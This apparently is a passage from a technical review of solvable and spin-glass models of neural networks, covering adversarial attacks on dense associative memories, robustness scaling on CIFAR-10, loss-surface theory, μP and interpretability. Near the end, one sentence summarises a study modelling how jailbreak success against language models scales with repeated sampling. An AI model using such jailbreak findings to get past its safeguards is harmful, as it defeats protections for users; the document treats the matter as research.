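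For the attack, the teacher is a noisy network with p = 2 and the student has an even p of at least 4. With p = 4, the student needs on the order of N² examples, compared with order N for a student with p = 2. Define α = 6M/N² for this case. At zero temperature, two forces act on the student's guess:

- All examples together pull it towards ξ* with a strength proportional to ηα(overlap with ξ*)^(p−1), where η depends on the teacher's temperature.
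- Each single example pulls it towards itself with a strength proportional to (overlap with that example)^(p−1).

The attacker starts from ξ* and replaces a fraction ε of its entries with those of one example. Since a typical example is nearly unrelated to ξ*, the overlap with ξ* falls to 1 − ε and the overlap with the example rises to ε. The student returns to ξ* if ε^(p−1) is less than ηα(1−ε)^(p−1). The largest tolerated attack is therefore

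ε* = (ηα)^(1/(p−1)) / (1 + (ηα)^(1/(p−1))).

For p = 4 and η = 1, ε* is 32% at α = 0.1, 50% at α = 1 and 67% at α = 8. About half of the replaced entries already had the right value, so the attacker changes only about half of them. Thériault reports that the formula agreed well with simulations of 1,024 neurons when the attacker used a typical example, and was still a reasonable approximation when the attacker used the example closest to ξ*.

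Random noise does much less damage. Replacing half of the entries with coin tosses lowers the overlap with ξ* just as much, but the overlap with any given example is only about 1/√N (0.03 for 1,024 neurons) instead of 0.5. At p = 4, the pull towards that example is about 4,000 times weaker, and it vanishes as N grows.

More examples make the student more robust because they all strengthen the pull towards ξ*, while the attack uses only one of them. Thériault and Tantari relate this to the observation that larger networks tend to be more robust, since the examples act as the student's parameters. But adding an example adds both parameters and data, so their effects cannot be separated in this model. In Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, where the number of parameters and the amount of data can vary separately, extra parameters often increased the robust error.

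The model also suggests why prototypes resist attack. If every example resembles ξ*, pushing the student towards one of them does no harm. This fits Krotov and Hopfield's images, in which a successful attack had to add recognisable parts of another digit. But the analogy is incomplete because the teacher has only one pattern, so the attacker has no prototype of a wrong class to aim for. The formula also covers only attacks that use a single example, and other attacks might need fewer changes.

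### Guarantees for finite networks

Gaikwad studied an attacker who strikes repeatedly during retrieval and derived guarantees for finite networks and patterns that need not be random. In each round, the attacker flips a fraction ρ of the neurons from right to wrong, and then every neuron updates once. The main theorem promises retrieval if the patterns are sufficiently distinct and

ρ < ½ [1/p − 2(p−1)M/N^(p−1)].

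The proof in the appendix gives a stricter limit, smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, where γ is the initial overlap with the target. The experiments used p = 3, random patterns and γ = 0.6. The measured threshold is the attack size at which half of the trials still succeeded.

| Neurons | Patterns | Measured threshold | Limit in the theorem | Limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 16% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
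| 500 | 2,500 | 14% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 18% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

In two of the four cases, the theorem's limit is above the measured threshold, so it is not a safe guarantee for these networks. The stricter limit holds in all four cases but is at most about half the measured threshold.

Attacking the most vulnerable neurons was no more effective than choosing neurons partly at random. At an overlap of 0.6, 20% of the neurons are already wrong, and flipping another 16% reduces the overlap to 0.28, which is close to the lowest overlap from which these networks recover, whichever neurons are wrong. Unlike the attack in Thériault and Tantari's model, neither attack steered the network towards another stored pattern.

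### The link to attention

Language models use attention layers to pass information between tokens. For each token, the layer compares a query vector with the key vectors of all available tokens and returns an average of their value vectors, with more weight on those whose keys match the query better.

A dense memory does the same calculation if F is exponential and the states are continuous vectors. One retrieval step replaces the state x by

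Σ_μ w_μ ξ^μ, with w_μ proportional to e^(β ξ^μ·x).

This is exactly the attention formula, with x as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. With two patterns, the weights are 73% and 27% when the scores β ξ^μ·x differ by 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% when the scores differ by 5. The theory of dense memories can therefore describe when a single attention step picks out one item and when it blends several.

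A language model is not necessarily a Hopfield network. Dehghani points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn separate keys and values and pass data through a series of different layers instead of repeating one update until it settles. With separate values, the output need not lower any energy. The number of random patterns an exponential memory can store grows exponentially with N, but this does not measure how many facts a language model knows, because the patterns in an attention layer come from the text it is currently processing. Dehghani also warns against assuming that other networks with steep activations share the robustness of dense memories. The formula for ε* in particular depends on binary patterns, a single teacher pattern and repeated updates, none of which an attention layer has.

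## Robustness of large networks compared with the models' predictions

The solvable models predict that robustness requires more data than ordinary accuracy, that increasing it can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that attacks work mainly through fragile directions. Their predictions differ on whether larger networks are more robust. Most of the evidence from deep networks comes from small photographs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error. On its main task, CIFAR-10, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Nobody can check every such perturbation, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

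### More data

In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian cluster model, one training example is enough for a low ordinary error, but the number needed for robustness grows as √d. Deep networks show a similar gap. A WideResNet, a standard type of image network, reaches about 96% accuracy after ordinary training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only about 55% robust accuracy after adversarial training on the same images.

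Most of the later progress came from adding artificial images to the training data. These images came from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The first four rows below are from a comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). The last row is the best network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

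| Generated images | WideResNet (depth-width) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million | 94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Only the second and third rows use the same network, and the third also involved three times as much training. The direction agrees with Schmidt and colleagues, but these rows don't test the √d rate because the image size is the same throughout.

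The source of the extra data is harder to reconcile with their theory, which counts independent examples. In the standard recipe, the diffusion model trains only on the original 50,000 images, so its output can add nothing about real photographs except what the model's design assumes about images. Schmidt and colleagues had allowed for this exception, since their lower bound need not hold for an algorithm with suitable built-in knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that generated data may also help because generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

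To find out how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the loss under attack with

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on image quality. Even with perfect images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed, so the prediction is a very long extrapolation. A plateau would fit the linear model of Tanner and colleagues, where the robust error approaches a positive constant, better than the Gaussian clusters, where enough data makes it negligible.

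*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. The record is now 75.28%, set by a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. As of July 2026, the leaderboard had no entry newer than 2024 (Bunzel, *VanillaBench*, 2026), so the record may understate what current methods could achieve.

### Larger networks

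Under the law of robustness, a smooth fit to noisy labels requires many parameters, but Hassani and Javanmard found that extra random features often raise the robust error. In the scaling study, larger networks helped if the amount of data grew too. With good generated images, ten times as much computation is best used to train a network with about three times as many parameters on about three times as many images. Increasing size without enough data wasted computation. For the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for an earlier one with 267 million.

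This does not refute Hassani and Javanmard. The fitted formula can only fall as N grows, so it cannot represent harm from extra parameters. The networks used for the fit also saw most images only once, so they had little opportunity to overfit, whereas Hassani and Javanmard's model fits a fixed training set without a penalty. Deep networks trained adversarially on a small fixed set do show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. The scaling study does not test the law of robustness either, because it did not measure how smoothly the networks fit noisy labels.

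Larger networks also seem to be more robust to changes that people can easily see. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 pretrained vision models on images with geometric masks, added objects, blur and other corruptions, or an artistic style. They measured how often these changes made a correct answer wrong. For every tenfold increase, this rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for parameters and 3.2 points for training images. The two figures come from separate fits, and the larger models also tended to have more data, so each figure includes some of the other effect. Curating the training data can make up for having less of it. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, although some of its closest competitors had trained on about 155 times as many images. The images were altered without access to the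 networks' weights, so these rates are weak evidence about the worst case.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks. The last column below gives the robust networks' average loss of ordinary accuracy relative to normally trained networks of exactly the same architecture. It includes only the robust networks for which such a comparison figure exists.

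| Task and attack size | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust network | Its robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The averages include many older networks, and the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate on unattacked images than the best ordinary one, which reaches 99.5%. About three quarters of the robust network's robust error is boundary error, on images that it classifies correctly when they are not attacked.

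Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task where the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy remains even with unlimited data. On CIFAR-10, at least part of the trade-off comes from a shortage of data, since both accuracies rose as the training set grew. Yang and colleagues argued that the trade-off is not inherent in the data, because images of different classes are more than twice the attack size apart.

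A small experiment with people casts doubt on that argument. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed any clear object, and in 39% of them most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Perturbations of 8/255 can therefore change what a picture shows, so classes can be closer together than the distances between sampled images suggest.

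On average, the three people recognised about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they had recognised all the other images in the attacked test set, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the plateau that the scaling formula predicts. This match could be a coincidence, since there were only three participants, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.5% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them.

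The invalid images resemble what Vilucchio and colleagues call inconsistent attacks, which change the true score. In their linear model, such attacks cause most of a good student's robust error. They seem to matter less on CIFAR-10, where 72% of the network's failures were on valid images, which a better classifier could get right. The comparison with the linear model is loose, because a photograph has no known true score. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

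### Fragile directions and transfer

In photographs, the fragile, low-variance features of Tanner and colleagues' model include fine detail. The variance of natural images is roughly inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency, so a pattern ten times finer has about a hundredth of the variance. As the linear theory would suggest, ordinary networks are often sensitive to changes in fine detail, and adversarial training makes them rely more on coarse structure.

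Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside adversarially trained networks. They took the features that feed the output layer, kept only the K principal components with the most variance, and measured accuracy as K increased. Ordinary accuracy kept improving, but robust accuracy rose and then fell, which suggests that attacks work disproportionately through the lower-variance components. In a network trained without generated images, robust accuracy was highest with nine components, while 14 were needed to keep 99% of the ordinary accuracy. With other training methods, robust accuracy peaked at as many as 23 components.

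The current CIFAR-10 robustness record comes from a related idea. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) argue that fragile features survive adversarial training in a weaker form. After training, they replace any internal feature value close to its average with that average, so small deviations cannot pass to the next layer. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Some of the gain might only mean that perturbations are harder to find, because the operation also blocks the gradients that many attacks follow. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

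If different networks rely on the same fragile features, a perturbation designed for one should often fool another. GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the 2,629 images that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network. This is weak evidence of transfer, since many of the images were invalid and GPT-4 did not classify the unaltered versions for comparison. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments are better evidence that networks share such features. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations can also fool people, and do so more easily when designed for a robust network. Robust networks may therefore rely on features closer to those people use.

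### How much of image space a class fills

The images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled from the regions an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to each class varied in almost every possible dimension, whereas photographs of one class vary in about ten. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix. It equals 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others.

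Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower dimension, but the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the dimension ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap in dimension between networks and natural images exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

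Larger images gave similar results. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the dimension exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. It exceeded 135,000 for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and was as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Almost all the generated images looked like noise to people. The exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional classes of robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, recognisable deer, dogs and horses appeared for classes with dimensions between 80 and 140.

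One experiment tested whether class regions with more dimensions lie closer to every image by measuring how far each sampled image had moved from the random noise it started as. The mean squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances and the same trend.

This test is partly circular. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident enough. If the class region is close to the starting noise, the resulting images are still mostly noise, so their measured dimension must be high. The correlation with robust accuracy avoids this problem, but adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness for separate reasons. An experiment that lowered the dimension directly would be stronger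 evidence.

The findings fit the theory of random two-layer networks well, since in those networks too, a short step from almost any input is enough to change the answer. They also avoid the main objection to Gilmer and colleagues' argument, that photographs are not spread out like points on a sphere.

A perceptron can be vulnerable without a mismatch of dimension. With Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions, the inputs that a perceptron assigns to one class vary fully in every direction except along its weight vector, so their participation ratio is at least 3,071. The same is true of the teacher, so even a student that matches the true classes perfectly is vulnerable. Dimension also cannot explain differences in robustness between perceptrons, because it is nearly the same for all of them. In Tanner and colleagues' model, those differences come from how a student divides its weights between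 robust and fragile features. Salvatore and colleagues found only slight agreement between the main directions of the class regions and those of natural images, even in robust networks, so the regions and the images differ in more than their number of dimensions.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all the models limit an attack by a norm, which is a poor measure of what people notice. Training against attacks limited by one norm gives incomplete protection against attacks limited by another. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images against ℓ∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 69.8% against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. The leading network of the same architecture on the ℓ2 leaderboard reached 85.0% before Amini and colleagues modified it. The linear theory predicts that the best defence depends on the norm, but it does not cover masks or changes of style. Zimmerli and colleagues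 trained networks on images with geometric masks and found that the protection extended to new mask shapes but not to new colours. Six people classified masked images from ten classes with over 93% accuracy, while several networks did much worse even with faint masks.

Most of the theory also leaves out pretraining. CLIP's class regions suggest that pretraining does not produce robustness by itself, but pretrained features can help adversarial training. Huang and colleagues rewarded a classifier for having internal features similar to those of a diffusion model. Without any generated images, this raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. The same method improved both accuracies on ImageNet, where they started from networks pretrained without labels. A theory of these gains would have to describe how features learned for one task change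 during adversarial training on another. The exact results on adversarial training cannot describe this change, or how a perturbation grows or fades from layer to layer in a deep network, because they cover only linear classifiers and networks with a fixed random first layer.

Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change every part of an input by a tiny amount, as they can with an image. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) treats text generation as sampling from a spin glass. In this model, the chance that all k sampled answers are safe falls as a power of k under weak attacks and exponentially with k under strong ones.

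## The dispute over what solvable models tell us about deep learning

Researchers disagree over how much the exact results for solvable models explain about the far larger networks people use, but nobody disputes the results themselves. In 2014, an attempt to treat a deep network directly as a spin glass produced an appealing explanation of why training works, but much of that explanation later failed.

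### The loss surface as a spin glass

Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum of the loss. This often happened with small networks, but researchers found that repeated training runs of larger networks gave very similar results. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, explained this by treating the loss as the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose minima mathematicians had already counted.

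Their starting point is exact. The output of a ReLU network with H layers of weights is a sum over all paths from an input coordinate to the output. If every unit on a path is active, the path contributes its input coordinate multiplied by the H weights along it. Otherwise it contributes nothing. Choromanska and colleagues then made several assumptions:

- Each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network all paths from the same coordinate share one value.
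- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
- The network has only Λ distinct weights, and every ordered product of H of them occurs equally often.
- The average squared weight is fixed.

Up to constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H},

where each index runs from 1 to Λ and the X are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The first assumption is drastic. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units and one output has 50,000 paths, so the model uses 50,000 independent random numbers where the real network has 100.

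When Λ is large, practically all local minima of this function lie in a narrow band above the lowest energy. The top of the band is at −2√((H−1)/H) Λ. For H = 3 this is −1.633Λ and the lowest energy is about −1.657Λ, so these minima are all within 1.5% of the lowest. Above the band, almost all points where the gradient vanishes are saddle points with many downhill directions. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends in the band. Finding the lowest minimum would take exponentially long, but they argued that it was not worth finding because it often leads to overfitting.

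They also trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden units on shrunken MNIST images. The test loss varied less from run to run in larger networks, as the energy did in larger simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41 as the networks grew, which supports the view that it is not worth searching long for the lowest training loss. But the experiments are weak evidence for the spin-glass model itself, because the theory concerns the training loss and large networks could give more uniform results for many other reasons.

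### What the mapping left out

Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions possibly unrealistic. A year later, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the labels and the non-linearity had disappeared from the final formula. The loss surface would therefore be the same for correct labels as for random ones.

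Kawaguchi kept only part of the assumptions about active paths. The averaged network is then linear in its input, and Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum. This result does not carry over to real networks. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proved under weak assumptions that non-linear networks have local minima that are not global, although this does not mean that training often ends in one.

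*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the mapping to almost any activation function and found the same number of minima to leading order, so the original result was not specific to ReLU units. But the choice of activation function matters in practice, and the theory cannot explain why because it gives the same result for all of them.

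They also tested the assumption about active paths. If it held, every hidden unit would be active on about the same share of images, but in small networks trained on MNIST the shares differed widely between units. They also cite evidence from the curvature of the loss: the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives follow a semicircular distribution in a spin glass, but in real networks a few are very large and a great many are close to zero.

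### Training compared with a glass

*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) compared the training of several networks, from a toy model to a ResNet, with the behaviour of a spherical spin glass after sudden cooling. Such a glass ages, meaning that the longer it has evolved, the longer it takes to move a given distance. The networks also aged while their loss was falling. In both cases, the slowdown seemed to come from a growing number of almost flat directions rather than from barriers between minima.

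The networks differed from the spin glass at the end of training. The spin glass's energy levels off near the top of the band of minima, and reaching the bottom would take exponentially long. The overparameterised networks reached a training loss close to zero, the lowest possible value. Ageing then stopped, and the weights drifted along the bottom of the loss surface. The spin-glass prediction that the global minimum is out of reach was therefore wrong for these networks.

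When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut one network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, the loss stayed well above zero and the dynamics of the weights resembled those of a glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates this behaviour from that of the larger network. Kerr Winter and Janssen confirmed a change in the final loss for networks with six hidden layers in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024). On 60,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten numbers, about 11,000 weights were enough to bring the loss close to zero.

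But these networks were only partly glass-like on either side of the change. When Kerr Winter and Janssen trained them with added thermal noise, the networks aged at low temperature, as glasses do. Neighbouring particles in a glass also trap each other in temporary cages, but no such trapping appeared in the weights. The time the weights took to move away from their earlier values also did not diverge at any temperature above zero.

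### The case for a theory of deep learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict averages, such as the loss, rather than the value of every weight. They base this argument on solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. They compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use as a guide to atoms they cannot.

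One of their main examples is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row and has no activation functions. Its output is linear in the input, but training is non-linear because the weights multiply each other. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training of such networks. With two layers and suitable starting weights, the network learns each independent correlation between inputs and outputs separately. If a correlation has strength s, the strength u that the network has learned so far obeys

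du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time measured in units set by the learning rate. A small u first grows exponentially at rate 2s and then levels off at s, so a correlation ten times weaker takes roughly ten times as long to learn. The network therefore learns in steps and picks up the strongest patterns first. Non-linear networks often do something similar.

Deep linear networks cannot learn a non-linear function. Kernel models can, but their features do not change during training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that solvable models combine feature learning with non-linear functions only in special cases, and that no general framework exists.

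### Explaining known facts afterwards

Critics reply that this work mostly explains facts that experimenters already knew and has done little for practice. Research on the "edge of stability" fits this description. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set with learning rate η, and found that the largest curvature of the loss rose during training and then stayed near 2/η. Elementary mathematics explains this value. In a direction with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before.

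Explaining why training does not then diverge took more theory. The growing oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, and equations published in 2025 closely approximate the resulting path. It is still unclear why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

An explanation found after the fact can still be right, and Simon and colleagues point out that the laws of Kepler and Ohm began as observations. A prediction made without fitting is stronger evidence, and theorists have made some such predictions for the learning curves of kernel models and small language models. For the robustness of deep networks, agreement with solvable models is mostly qualitative.

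Critics also object that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so even a complete version would leave out much of what people want to know. Simon and colleagues largely accept this division of labour, comparing their subject to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology.

### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

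Others think the main thing missing is a theory of data. No learning method does well on every task, so the success of neural networks must depend on structure that real data have in common. Large networks can also fit random labels, so their ability to fit the training set does not explain why they generalise. On this view, elaborate theories of networks explain little about language models because they describe the data too crudely. The spin-glass model is an extreme case, since its loss does not depend on the labels at all. The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Local minima in training of neural networks* contrasted explanations based on high dimension with the view that training is easy because of the data.

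But data cannot be the whole explanation either. Wei and colleagues found that, on the same images, a pretrained network that keeps adapting its features makes fewer errors than kernel regression on fixed features. Simon and colleagues conclude that we need both a theory of the structure of data and a theory of how networks learn it.

### The exception: hyperparameter transfer

Even critics usually grant one practical success, hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Trying many values on the largest networks takes too much computation, but hyperparameter transfer lets researchers find good values on a narrow network and reuse them on a wide one.

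To keep the effect of a training step the same at every width, the learning rate for a hidden layer trained with the Adam algorithm must fall as 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The initial weights are random, so the terms in a unit's weighted sum partly cancel, and when the inputs have typical size 1, weights of size 1/√n keep the sum at order 1. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. With learning rate η, Adam changes each weight by about η in one step, which can change the sum by about nη. If 0.001 is the best learning rate with 256 inputs, the layer needs about 0.00003 with 8,192.

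Feature learning needs a different scaling of the output layer. If the network adds up n hidden units and divides the total by √n, a training step that shifts every unit by δ in a helpful direction changes the output by √n δ. With 10,000 units, a shift of 0.01 in each changes the output by 1, so the hidden units barely change and training is lazy. Dividing by n instead makes the output change by only δ, so the hidden units have to change substantially, which allows feature learning.

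Greg Yang and Edward Hu combined such scalings in 2021 in the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. According to Simon and colleagues, their analysis covers all scalings that neither blow up nor become trivial at infinite width. Features stay frozen under some of these scalings and evolve under others, and μP is the choice that lets them evolve. In an experiment with transformers on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scaling but stayed almost constant under μP. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

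Critics say practitioners could have found the rule by experiment or with a simple toy model. The calculation above supports them, since it only requires distinguishing sums whose terms cancel from sums whose terms add up. However, several groups introduced the division by n in 2018 in theoretical work on infinitely wide two-layer networks, years before anyone used it to transfer learning rates. The general analysis also gives a reason to prefer μP to the other possible scalings.

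The theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well. It describes infinite width, whereas practical networks are much narrower than the number of examples they train on. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate converges quickly as width grows, and the evidence on why it does is still partial. The rule also does not predict how large the error will be. It is therefore a success for the study of infinite-width limits more than for models whose error theorists can calculate exactly.

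### Judging a network by its weights

In *SETOL* ("semi-empirical theory of learning", 2025), Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs try to judge the quality of a trained network without any test data. For each layer's weight matrix W, they calculate the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. For random weights, these fill a range with a sharp upper edge. After training, there is often a tail of much larger eigenvalues, whose density falls roughly as λ^(−α).

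Martin and Michael Mahoney had earlier found that α correlates with test accuracy in published networks, and proposed a value near 2 as ideal. SETOL is an attempt to derive such measures from a teacher–student calculation in which the trained layer acts as the teacher. It is semi-empirical because its formulas use the measured eigenvalues. The calculation also gives a new condition for an ideal layer, that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1.

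Martin and Hinrichs checked the theory's assumptions on a small three-layer network and found good agreement. In that network and in large published ones, the new condition and the older rule for α mostly identified the same layers as ideal. This overlap is limited support, because both measures come from the same eigenvalues and could be wrong together.

Comparisons with test accuracy are more informative, but their results are mixed. In networks from a public contest on predicting generalisation, Martin and Mahoney found that measures based on the shape of the tail worked well among networks of equal depth but could fail when networks of different depths were pooled. A low α may therefore help to compare similar networks without being a general measure of quality.

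### Theory for interpretability

Some theorists now apply these methods to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside trained networks. Simon and colleagues list assumptions in that field that theory could test, for example that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space and that only a few features matter for any one input.

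Interpretability researchers found that a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, represents numbers by sines and cosines of angles, which turns addition into rotation. Several groups of theorists, including Marchetti and colleagues in 2026, have since tried to derive why training leads to this solution. In the same year, Karkada and colleagues studied how correlations in the data shape the geometry of a network's features. A separate programme, developmental interpretability, uses a Bayesian theory of learning to describe training as a series of phase transitions.

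Critics answer that the simplest theory has so far been the most useful for interpretability. The toy models of superposition needed little mathematics, yet they helped motivate sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features.
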